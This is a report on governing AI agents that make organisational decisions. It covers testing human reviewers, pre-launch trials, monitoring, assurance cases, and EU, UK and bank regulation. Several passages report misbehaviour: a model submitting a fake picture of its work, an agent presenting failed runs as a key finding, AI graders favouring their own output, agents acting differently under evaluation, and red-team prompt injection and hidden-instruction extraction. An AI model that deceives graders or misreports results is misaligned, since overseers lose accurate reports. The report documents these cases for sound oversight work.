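With 50 planted errors, the careful reviewer should stop about 30 and the random reviewer about one. Even ten planted errors would usually be enough to tell these two apart, because the random reviewer has an 80% chance of stopping none. Smaller differences between reviewers take more planted errors to detect. A reviewer whose true catch rate is 60% would typically score between 46% and 74% on a test of 50, so the organisation shouldn't read much into a gap of a few points between colleagues.

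The result of the test depends on which errors are planted. The *EduPanel* experts caught 29% of the smallest planted errors and 55% of the largest, so a company could make its reviewers look good by planting only obvious mistakes. The test should also record whether the reviewer stopped the action, because those experts often recognised a bad rating from the AI but rarely changed their own.

Planting errors tests reviewers only on the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant, and reviewers who know about the tests may be more careful than usual. That extra care is welcome if the tests continue, but a single announced test would probably overstate how well they normally catch mistakes.

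### Approve each decision or supervise the system?

People who accept that human review is unreliable still disagree about what to do. Some want a person at every consequential decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to judge an agent's work while it runs, because reviews of its output miss errors and nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance. The EDPS also considers oversight most important at this stage, because a person can still intervene before a decision takes effect. If an agent wrongly refuses someone a benefit, a later audit may correct the record, but the claimant will already have gone without the money. The law also sometimes requires human involvement.

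The EDPS thinks adding a person is not enough, because reviewers need the means to intervene, the relevant information, the authority to overrule the system and a real intention to prevent harm. They also need time. Some evidence suggests that close supervision can work. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising a web agent were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they concentrated on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the rest of the page.

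The opposing view is that people should supervise the system as a whole by setting its limits, watching for problems, checking a sample of its decisions and stopping it when necessary. IMDA leans towards this view for routine work because it considers continuous human oversight of every workflow impractical at scale. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for more approvals can also make a system less safe. It compares a safeguard that sends a reviewer five requests a day with one that sends 500. A reviewer who gets 500 may have already clicked "approve" 300 times when a dangerous request arrives, even though that safeguard looks stricter.

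Anthropic has acted on this view by making its automated check the default for many users. It also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This wasn't a controlled experiment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as the kind of work involved.

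The automated check also makes mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A check for destructive or unauthorised commands would also probably let through the order for 300 chairs.

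Sampling doesn't fill that gap. The purchasing agent described earlier raises 2,000 orders a month, of which about 10 are wrong. A 5% sample would cover 100 orders, and in about 60% of months it would include none of the wrong ones. Over a year or two, the company could get a rough idea of the agent's error rate, but it would find few of the individual mistakes, and only after the agent had placed the orders.

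The choice therefore depends heavily on volume. If the purchasing agent proposes five new suppliers a month, someone can investigate each one properly, and a bad supplier could do enough damage to justify the time. Reviewing all 2,000 orders would pay for itself only if reviewers prevented about 83% of the losses. People caught 14% of the dangerous commands, 39% of the hidden coding errors and 44% of the wrong video ratings. Purchase orders may be easier to judge than any of these, so before deciding, the company should plant errors among its own orders and measure how many reviewers catch. If it chooses an automated check, it should test the check with the same errors.

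## What evidence shows that an agent is fit for a decision?

If human reviewers miss many of an agent's mistakes, the deployer needs to know how often the agent makes them. Before launch, the deployer should have evidence that the agent does the job well enough, keeps to its limits and copes when something goes wrong. After launch, it should have evidence that this is still true, even if the agent's model, tools or workload have changed. The evidence also has to be about the decision in question, because an agent that writes excellent reports on office furniture may still be bad at buying furniture.

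### Tests before launch

IMDA suggests testing four things before an agent goes live. The table applies them to the purchasing agent described earlier, which can raise orders of up to £10,000 with approved suppliers.

| What to test | Example | The agent fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | A department asks for 12 monitors. | The order has the wrong item, quantity, price or address. |
| Compliance with policy | A department asks for equipment costing £14,000. | It does not seek approval, or it splits the order. |
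| Tool use | Testers examine every call to the supplier database and the order system. | It uses the wrong tool, permission or input, or orders before it has checked the price. |
| Robustness | The order system stops responding just after the agent submits an order. | It submits the order again without checking whether the first one went through. |

An agent can produce the right purchase order and still break a rule along the way, so IMDA recommends testing the whole workflow as well as the final output. If several agents work together, the deployer should test them separately and as a group. A purchasing agent and a stock-control agent might each work well alone but buy the same printer paper twice when they run together.

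The test environment should resemble the real one as closely as is safe. A realistic test of a purchasing agent would buy real goods, so the company might instead use a copy of its order system with the real catalogue and imaginary suppliers. Even a good copy can omit problems that occur in practice, such as a supplier changing its product codes without warning. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) warn in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* that moving agents from simulated settings to the real world brings many hidden difficulties. An agent may also behave differently under evaluation than in use.

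IMDA recommends varied test cases and several runs of each, with small changes to the wording where needed. Testers should also try to exploit the agent's tendencies. Knovel tested City Developments' internal agent for data leaks by exploiting its tendency to be helpful. Knovel gave the agent partly correct versions of its hidden instructions and watched whether the agent would correct the mistakes or fill in the gaps.

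### Singapore's tests of computer-use agents

Google and three Singapore government agencies had their computer-use agents check government digital services for faults, test the safety of chatbots, and help people apply for social assistance.

For the chatbot work, the agent had to enter prompts designed to make a chatbot break its safety rules. The testers based these prompts on real attacks, which vary in length, language and format. The agent handled the languages and formats well, but it relied on screenshots and had trouble reproducing longer responses accurately. A test set of short, tidy examples would probably not have revealed this problem.

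The agent worked with real chatbots, some of which the testers kept in a separate test environment for safety. Using real chatbots let the testers see whether the agent could refresh a session or try again when it reached a usage limit or a page loaded slowly.

The testers chose attacks to suit the agent's work. They used the malicious chatbot described earlier because the agent had to talk to unfamiliar chatbots. A company testing a purchasing agent might instead hide an instruction in a supplier's quotation.

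The testers also recorded the agent's reasoning at each step. These records suggested why the social-assistance agent had disclosed too much, which could help developers write more specific instructions. People reviewed the agents' work throughout, because an agent that can use a whole browser can do things that nobody thought to test. IMDA's account gives no overall failure rates or pass marks, so it is useful for finding failures but not for deciding how many are acceptable.

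Agents have become fairly good at operating computers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, with each task taking about 40 minutes. An earlier OpenAI model scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes per task. OpenAI has since released newer models, but even a much higher score would not be enough for a company that cannot tolerate one wrong payment in a hundred.

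### How many trials are enough?

If the purchasing agent completes 300 test orders without a failure, its true failure rate may still be above zero. If the rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and a higher rate would make such a run less likely. A clean run of 300 therefore supports a failure rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives a quick estimate of this limit.

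| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Wrong orders a month at that rate, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 300 | 20 |
| 0.5% | About 600 | 10 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | 2 |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | About 30,000 | 0.2, or one every five months |

The earlier estimate of this agent's losses assumed that 0.5% of its orders were wrong, so 300 clean trials would not be enough to support it. The number of trials in the last row equals the number of orders the company places in 15 months. Grading alone would cost £100,000 if a person paid £40 an hour spent five minutes on each trial.

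These figures assume trials with no failures. With one failure, the company would need about 475 trials to support a failure rate below 1%. It also can't keep running batches of 300 until one has no failures and report only that one, because an agent with a 1% failure rate would produce such a batch by chance about once in 20 attempts.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Running 30 different orders ten times each gives 300 trials, but if the agent either always succeeds or always fails on a given order, the company has learned about only 30 cases. Zero failures would then support a failure rate below about 10%. Agents often vary from one run to the next, so repeated runs are still worth doing, but they are no substitute for testing more cases.

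The trials must also represent the agent's real work. Choosing them at random from last year's orders is better than letting the developers write them, but this leaves out anything new this year, and attacks still need separate tests.

When a failure would be rare and severe, it is often easier to block the action that would cause it than to show by testing that the agent won't take that action. If a company's order system blocks anything above £10,000, the company can inspect that rule and try a few dozen times to get around it. These checks are stronger evidence than thousands of ordinary orders, in which the agent may never have tried to exceed the limit.

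### Errors over many steps

An agent that seems reliable at each step can be much less reliable over a whole task. If each step of a 20-step task succeeds 99% of the time, all 20 succeed only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). For the whole task to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time.

This calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent, that the agent cannot correct them and that any one of them ruins the task. Agents can often do better than these assumptions imply. If the agent noticed and corrected half its errors, each step would effectively succeed 99.5% of the time, and the whole task would succeed about 90% of the time.

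Errors may also occur together. Suppose the only cause of failure is a corrupt supplier record that affects 1% of orders and makes every step of those orders fail. Each step would still succeed 99% of the time, but so would the whole task. A deployer therefore has to test complete tasks, because it can't tell from the individual steps whether its agent completes 82% of tasks or 99%.

### How well do agents do real work?

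The Remote Labor Index measures whether agents can complete real freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety and the AI company Scale AI created it from 240 projects in 23 fields, totalling more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The projects include architecture, video animation, software and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's version, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. An agent's score is the share of projects on which they rate its work at least as good as the professional's.

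Scores on the index have risen quickly. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached about 16%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, which would be 99 of the 240 projects. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called this a large and important gain.

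Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on its own staff's work. In October it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research and writing short reports. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, its own workspace and one attempt without help, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, say they would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

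One of the mistakes was hard to spot. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models with too low a token budget, the limit on how much text a model can process or produce. As a result, 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A purchasing agent could similarly treat a database error as proof that a supplier had nothing in stock.

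*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, reported hand-graded results for newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, and none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied on Epoch's index of general benchmarks, so a company that chose between them on general scores alone could have missed a 17-point difference on the work it needed done.

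Freelance projects and research tasks are quite different from purchasing, and most are probably harder, so these results don't settle whether a particular firm should let an agent place orders. An agent that fails 59% of freelance projects could still be excellent at reordering printer paper. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Results on the remaining tasks therefore understate how much of Epoch's work a model can do.

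Some failures are also harder to undo than others. A client can send back a poor animation, but a wrong order may already have shipped. The Remote Labor Index measures the quality of what an agent delivers, not whether it kept to a spending limit or used only the files it was supposed to.

The results also depend on the system around the model. For the July results, a second agent acted as a demanding client and sent faulty work back for correction, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. The budget limit for each project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. A company that runs the same model without the second agent, or on a smaller budget, may get much worse work.

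Epoch's scoring is a poor model for testing a purchasing agent. An order with the right item, quantity, price and address but the wrong supplier would score 80% for meeting four of five requirements, but the company should count it as a failure.

### Who grades the tests?

People graded the work in both projects, but human grading is slow and expensive for thousands of trials. IMDA suggests using fixed rules to check structured steps, such as whether the agent called the right tool, and people or AI models to judge less structured material, such as the agent's reasoning. It still calls for some human review when AI models do the grading.

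AI graders can be far too generous. The Center for AI Safety tried them on the Remote Labor Index after calibrating them on older models. According to 新智元, the graders ranked newer models roughly correctly but overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8 about 2.5-fold. In one 3D-modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of its work, which a grader could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape. Hong found that AI models preferred their own work to better work by people.

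A lenient grader also makes the sample-size calculation too optimistic. If it detects only half of all failures, 300 trials without a reported failure support a true failure rate below about 2%, not 1%. A deployer can check for this by having people grade a random sample of the trials, including ones that the AI grader passed. People can grade purchase orders more easily than animations, since most purchase orders have a definite right answer.

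### Monitoring after launch

Once the agent is live, telemetry can show whether it still behaves as it did in the tests. For each order, the purchasing agent's telemetry might include the user's request, the model version, the documents the agent read, its tool calls and their results, any approvals or refusals, and the time and cost.

IMDA recommends separately monitoring the exchange with the user, the tool calls and the model's reasoning, to help locate the source of a failure. If a department receives the wrong size of paper, for example, the employee may have asked for the wrong size, the agent may have misread the request, or the supplier's catalogue may have returned the wrong product.

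Some alerts can be simple, such as one for attempted unauthorised access or too many repeated tool calls in a short time. Others use statistics to find unusual behaviour, or a second agent to watch the first. IMDA acknowledges that extracting useful information from large logs is hard, especially when serious problems need an immediate response. The purchasing agent, for example, would log 40,000 steps a month if each of its 2,000 monthly orders took 20 steps.

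Alerts will also include false alarms. Suppose 10 of the 2,000 orders are wrong, and an alert catches half of those but also flags 1% of the sound ones. The staff would get about 25 alerts a month, five of them real, which is manageable. If the alert flagged 10% of the sound orders, the staff would have to look through about 200 false alarms to find the same five mistakes.

A gradual decline is harder to notice. If the agent's error rate doubled from 0.5% to 1%, a random sample of 100 orders a month would still contain no errors in about 36% of months, compared with 60% before. The company might need many months of samples to be sure the rate had risen.

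The company can find problems sooner by continuing to test the agent after launch, as IMDA recommends. Repeating a fixed set of test orders every week and after every change makes it easier to compare the agent's performance over time. IMDA also wants companies to use what they learn from monitoring to improve their tests and training data. This is sensible, but once developers have used a case to fix the agent, success on that case is no longer good evidence of how the agent will handle new ones. The company should therefore keep some test cases that the developers never see.

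### What the agent's reasoning can show

An agent's written reasoning may not explain its action, because it is text the model generates, not a direct record of the calculations behind the action. It may include a factor that made no difference to the action or omit one that did.

Suppose the purchasing agent chooses Supplier A and writes that A delivers fastest. The company can rerun the case with the same delivery time for every supplier. If the agent still chooses A but now cites price, delivery speed probably wasn't decisive. The company could then reverse the order of the suppliers. An agent that usually picks the first supplier listed has a fault that the company would not have found by reading its written reasons.

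Written reasoning is still useful for suggesting what to test, as it was for Singapore's social-assistance agent. The company should then make a change based on that suggestion and see whether the agent's behaviour improves.

### Why a complete log does not show that a decision was right

A log might record every step of an order for 40 laptops without showing that the department already had them. To discover that, someone has to compare the order with information outside the log, such as the department's inventory. Solozobov makes a related distinction between compliance evidence, which shows that an organisation followed its process, and governance evidence, which lets someone judge whether the process was adequate for the risks.

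In his fraud detection example, a model gives a payment a risk score of 0.72. The threshold for human review is 0.75, so the payment goes through, and it later proves to be fraudulent. The system followed its rule. The investigators need to know whether the score was wrong, whether 0.75 was a sensible threshold for that type of payment, and what information the organisation had when it chose that threshold.

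An organisation may also learn the right answer late or never. A company usually learns within weeks whether it bought the wrong laptops, but an employer that rejects a candidate will probably never find out how well that person would have done the job. For such cases, Solozobov proposes checking whether the records are complete enough for someone to judge a decision later, and watching for warning signs such as changes in the data or in how long decisions take. But this monitoring would miss a mistake that the agent has made since its first day, because the mistake would cause no change.

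Solozobov compares how well different systems can supply six kinds of evidence about their decisions. A system of fixed rules can supply five of them almost automatically, while a system of several agents supplies none of them fully, because the agents divide up the decision and often keep separate records. He bases this comparison on an analysis of how such systems work and did not measure real ones.

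### An assurance case for the purchasing agent

An assurance case is a structured argument that leads from evidence to a claim. Writing one means explaining how test results, logs and stop drills each support the decision to use the agent, which makes them easier to judge together. Engineers have long written similar arguments, called safety cases, for railways and nuclear plants.

The purchasing agent's deployer might start with this claim: "From January to June, this version of the agent can raise orders of up to £10,000 with approved suppliers without prior approval. Its mistakes will cost less than £8,000 a month on average, and it cannot commit more than £500,000 in a day." The deployer would then break the claim into smaller ones and give evidence for each.

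| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets fewer than 0.5% of orders wrong. | It completes 600 different orders, chosen at random from last year's, and human graders find no failures. | This year's orders include new kinds of product. |
| A wrong order costs £800 on average. | Past wrong orders averaged £4,000, and the company could not recover 20% of the money. | The agent's mistakes take longer to notice than an employee's, so fewer are still possible to cancel. |
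| The agent cannot exceed its limits. | Testers try to split orders, pass the daily cap and use other keys. The order system refuses every attempt. | The agent can reach a key that the testers did not find. |
| Staff can stop the agent within a minute. | They do so in three unannounced drills. | All three drills took place in office hours. |
| The company will notice if the agent gets worse. | Staff secretly switch to a weaker model in a test environment, and the weekly tests detect it. | The real decline affects orders that the weekly tests do not cover. |

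The first two claims support the figure for average losses. The third supports the daily limit, and the last two concern what happens if the agent goes wrong later. Someone who disagrees with the conclusion can point to the row they doubt.

The right-hand column is the most important, and someone other than the agent's developers should try to add to it. The developers want to launch the agent and may look mainly for evidence in its favour. Suppose a reviewer points out that last year's orders included no medical equipment, which the company is about to start buying. The company could test the agent on medical orders, accept the extra risk, or narrow the claim so that the agent handles only the products it has already bought.

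Doubts about the claims add up. If a finance director thinks the five claims are independent and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is about 77%. More evidence for a claim that is already strong would barely change that figure. The company would do better to work on the weakest claim, perhaps by holding a stop drill on a Sunday night.

Even with an assurance case, the person who accepts the risk has to decide whether £8,000 a month is an acceptable loss. The case helps show what the company must repeat after a change. If the vendor replaces the model in March, the 600 trials and the weekly tests no longer describe the agent in use, and the company needs new ones. The order system has not changed, so its refusals of oversized orders still count as evidence.

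## What does the law require when an agent decides?

A company can choose to accept £8,000 a month in losses from bad purchase orders. It has less freedom when an agent's mistakes affect other people, such as job applicants, borrowers or benefit claimants. Most of the binding rules depend on what the agent decides and about whom. They apply to an agent much as they would to simpler software.

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules for deployers, but the main ones don't apply until December 2027. Data-protection, banking and discrimination laws already apply.

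### Which decisions does the EU AI Act treat as high-risk?

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk in two situations. One is when the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as a medical device. The other matters more for organisational decisions. It arises when the provider intends the system for a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the eight areas in which these uses fall:

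- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private services and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- courts and democratic processes

Only the specific uses listed within each area count. The table applies the list to some typical agents.

| What the agent does | High-risk under Annex III? |
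|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants | Yes |
| Assesses a person's creditworthiness | Yes |
| Assesses a company's creditworthiness from its accounts | No |
| Decides for a public authority who is eligible for a benefit | Yes |
| Prices a person's life or health insurance | Yes |
| Orders monitors from approved suppliers | No |
| Edits a company's booking database | Normally no |

"High-risk" in the Act therefore means something different from "high-stakes". The Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, not the deployer's money. A purchasing agent that could lose £960,000 to a fraudster is outside Annex III, and the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database most likely was too.

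Adding a person to approve the agent's decisions does not change the agent's classification, because the Commission's draft treats human oversight as a legal requirement for high-risk systems. A provider can claim an exemption only if the system does one of four limited things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already completed, flag departures from past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare for an assessment. Even then, the exemption is unavailable if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work. An agent that scores job candidates will almost always profile them.

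Splitting the work among several agents does not help either. Suppose one agent extracts qualifications from CVs, another compares them with the job description and a third writes the shortlist. The Commission would assess all three as one system because together they influence who gets an interview, even though the first agent might look like a narrow procedural tool. A component can be exempt only if it is separable from the rest and does not shape the decision.

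General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their providers advertise them for almost anything. If the sales material and instructions present an agent as broadly useful and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the agent's intended purpose. Excluding CV screening in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertisements showed the agent doing it. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this a very significant expansion that could bring providers and deployers of agentic systems under the high-risk rules.

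A deployer can also become a provider. If a company buys an ordinary office agent and uses it to rank applicants, this new purpose makes the agent high-risk. The company then takes on the provider's much heavier duties, which include technical documentation and an assessment that the system conforms to the Act.

The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version would not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But they show how the Commission is likely to read it.

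### What will deployers have to do?

The deployer of a high-risk system has a fairly short list of duties, set out in *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission. For an employer whose agent ranks job applicants, the main ones would be:

1. **Instructions.** Use the agent as the provider's instructions say.
2. **Oversight.** Assign people who have the competence, training, authority and support to oversee it.
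3. **Input data.** Make sure that any data the employer controls is relevant and sufficiently representative.
4. **Monitoring.** Watch how the agent works. If it may endanger people's health, safety or rights, suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities.
5. **Incidents.** Report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider.
6. **Logs.** Keep the automatic logs under the employer's control for at least six months.
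7. **Notice.** Tell applicants that the agent is helping to decide about them. If the agent also affects existing staff, tell them and their representatives before using it.

The duty to inform applicants applies even when an agent only assists with a decision, so an employer cannot avoid it by having a recruiter make the final choice.

The oversight duty is stronger than a general call for "meaningful" review, because an inspector can check whether a reviewer had training and could overrule the agent. As evidence, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests documenting the reviewer's name and authority, the events that trigger an intervention, the escalation route and what happened, so an organisational chart is not enough. But Article 26 sets no minimum for how many errors reviewers must catch, so the programmers who missed 61% of hidden coding errors might well have satisfied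 it.

The duty to keep logs also has a gap, because it covers only logs the deployer controls, and a company that uses an agent on a vendor's servers may control very few. The contract terms on test evidence and audit access that Forvis Mazars recommends would help fill this gap.

Some deployers must also assess the agent's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The rule, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone using AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price their life or health insurance. The assessment describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, who it could harm, how people will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if harm occurs. A private manufacturer that uses an AI agent for hiring would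 not normally have to do this assessment, although data-protection law will probably require it to assess the effects on applicants' privacy.

A financial institution that complies with the EU's financial rules on internal governance counts as meeting the Act's monitoring duty, and it can keep the agent's logs with its other regulatory records.

A deployer that breaks these rules could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

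### When do the duties apply?

The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days beforehand. One reason was that the technical standards providers are supposed to use to show compliance were late.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI, and a duty to promote staff's knowledge of AI |
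| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Latest date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The Omnibus did not change the text of Article 26, so the deployer's duties are the same, but they start 16 months later. It did change some neighbouring rules. When a deployer becomes a provider by changing an agent's purpose, the original provider must now supply technical documentation, information about the system's known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider can avoid this by clearly stating that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Many vendors of general-purpose agents will presumably do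 so.

Systems already on the market before the high-risk rules begin are also exempt, unless their design changes significantly after that date. A vendor that first sells a hiring agent in November 2027 can keep selling the same design in 2028 without meeting the new requirements. Conventional software could stay exempt for years. An agent is less likely to, because its vendor may replace the underlying model several times a year, and a replacement could well count as a significant change. The exemption also gives vendors a perverse incentive to delay improvements.

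A few duties already apply. Since February 2025, for example, employers have not been allowed to use AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, which limits what an agent may do in a video interview. Steptoe, another law firm, notes that the transparency duties generally kept their start date of August 2026. Under these duties, providers must design AI systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A company that builds its own customer-service agent is the provider, so it must do this itself.

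The Omnibus weakened a duty that applies to every deployer, even one using a low-risk purchasing agent. Deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Under the new wording, they must take measures to help staff learn about it but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Decisions without a human being

Since 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan online and rejecting a job applicant are standard examples. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the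 person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

Whether the rule applies then depends on the word "solely". The EU's data-protection authorities have said that a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The Polish employment advisers whose managers prohibited overrides would probably have failed this test, as would a recruiter who rejects applicants too quickly to have read their CVs.

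The law may treat a decision as automated even when a human makes the final choice, if an automated score has largely determined the outcome. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sold scores to lenders, made an automated decision when it produced a score if the lender drew strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a hiring agent whose ranking determines whom recruiters call. If recruiters followed the AI as closely as the participants in the hiring experiment did, their employer would have trouble arguing that the recruiters made the decisions.

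The UK relaxed its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on this took effect in February 2026. The Act generally allows significant automated decisions if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

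The British law also defines a solely automated decision as one taken with no "meaningful human involvement". When an organisation judges whether there was such involvement, it must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations that specify which kinds of involvement are meaningful. The definition does not specify how much time, information or independence a reviewer needs.

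EU and UK law differ most when an agent decides alone. Suppose a letting company's agent rejects a prospective tenant after reading bank statements and references. In the EU, the company must make sure the decision falls under one of the three exceptions before it uses the agent. In the UK, it can usually go ahead but must give the applicant a way to challenge the result. If the agent rejects 1,000 people and only 20 complain, the other 980 decisions may go unchecked under the UK safeguards.

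The UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned in a January 2026 report that agents could greatly increase the number of automated decisions, and that organisations might define an agent's purpose too broadly so that it can handle open-ended tasks. Organisations stay responsible for how their agents use personal data. Data-protection law already requires them to use no more personal data than they need for their purpose, which gives some legal force to IMDA's advice on limiting an agent's data and tools.

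Neither the EU nor the UK requires deployers to test their human reviewers with planted errors. Such a test would still be some of the best evidence a deployer could offer that human involvement was real. But a poor result could become evidence against the deployer, which may discourage companies from running one.

### How banks challenge their models

Banks had rules for unreliable models long before AI agents. In model risk management, they inventory, validate, challenge and monitor the models they rely on. Its central idea is "effective challenge", which American regulators set out in 2011. This means that objective, well-informed people examine a model critically, find its limitations and get them fixed. They need the right incentives, enough expertise and enough influence for others to act on what they find.

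Suppose a bank's model predicts that 200 of 10,000 new loans will default. A challenger would ask what data the developers used and whether it included a recession, test the model on other borrowers, and compare its forecast with what happened. If 300 loans defaulted, the bank would have to explain the difference and perhaps limit the model's use until someone corrected it. This would not be effective challenge if the lending department could ignore the challenger's findings.

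On 17 April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve issued the new version as SR 26-2 and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces the change, and Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) compares the two versions.

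| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a model | A quantitative method that produces quantitative estimates | A "complex" method of this kind, excluding simple arithmetic and fixed rules |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Review of models | At least once a year | No fixed schedule |
| Challengers' independence | Detailed advice, such as linking pay to the quality of reviews | Enough independence to remain objective |
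| The board | Approves policies every year | Clear roles and accountability |
| Vendors' models | Evidence from the vendor, independent validation and a contingency plan | An understanding of the model, monitoring, and comparison with actual outcomes |
| Size of bank | No general threshold | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |

Under the guidance, banks should put more work into models that matter more. A model's importance depends on its purpose and on how much the bank's decisions rely on it. For an unimportant model, the bank may only need to keep it on a list, monitor it and watch for changes that would make it important.

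The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". This is defensible because the guidance covers methods that turn data into numerical estimates, while an agent might send an email, choose a document or make a payment. Applying rules written for credit scores could lead banks to document an agent at length without testing what it does.

The exclusion also means that the guidance may cover only part of the system behind a decision. For example, a lending agent might read an applicant's documents, pick out their income, enter it into a conventional credit-scoring model and draft a decision from the result. The guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent, even though a sound model would give the wrong score if the agent entered $48,000 instead of $84,000. A bank that validated only the model could miss the most likely source of error.

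Sullivan & Cromwell point out that the revised guidance still expects banks to use their broader risk management and governance to decide what controls AI agents need. The guidance is not enforceable, and the OCC says that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. But supervisors can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. American lenders must also generally give specific reasons when they refuse credit, whether a person or an agent made the decision. An agent's written reasoning may not explain its action, so a bank should not simply copy that reasoning into the refusal letter.

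In April the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including agents. Such a request gathers views and creates no duties, so even if it came soon, American banks would have to rely on their general obligations for some time.

A bank could apply effective challenge to the lending agent anyway. The challengers would run the same application several times, change one document at a time, submit forged payslips, and compare the figures the agent picked with those an experienced underwriter would use. They would also need the power to stop the launch. The vendor may refuse to reveal how its model works, which would make the challenge harder, but the challengers could still test the agent's behaviour from outside.

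A lending agent that is outside the specific guidance in New York could be covered in London and, from late 2027, Singapore. Since May 2024, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has applied its supervisory statement SS1/23 to banks that use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. The statement's definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, so it could cover an agent that writes a credit memo. The PRA also expects these banks to make a senior manager responsible for model risk. The Singaporean central bank's guidelines will cover agents because they apply to all AI.

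All three sets of guidance describe what supervisors expect and are not statutes. But a supervisor can cause problems for a bank that ignores its expectations, so in practice the guidance often carries more weight than the voluntary frameworks.

### Who is liable for an agent's mistake?

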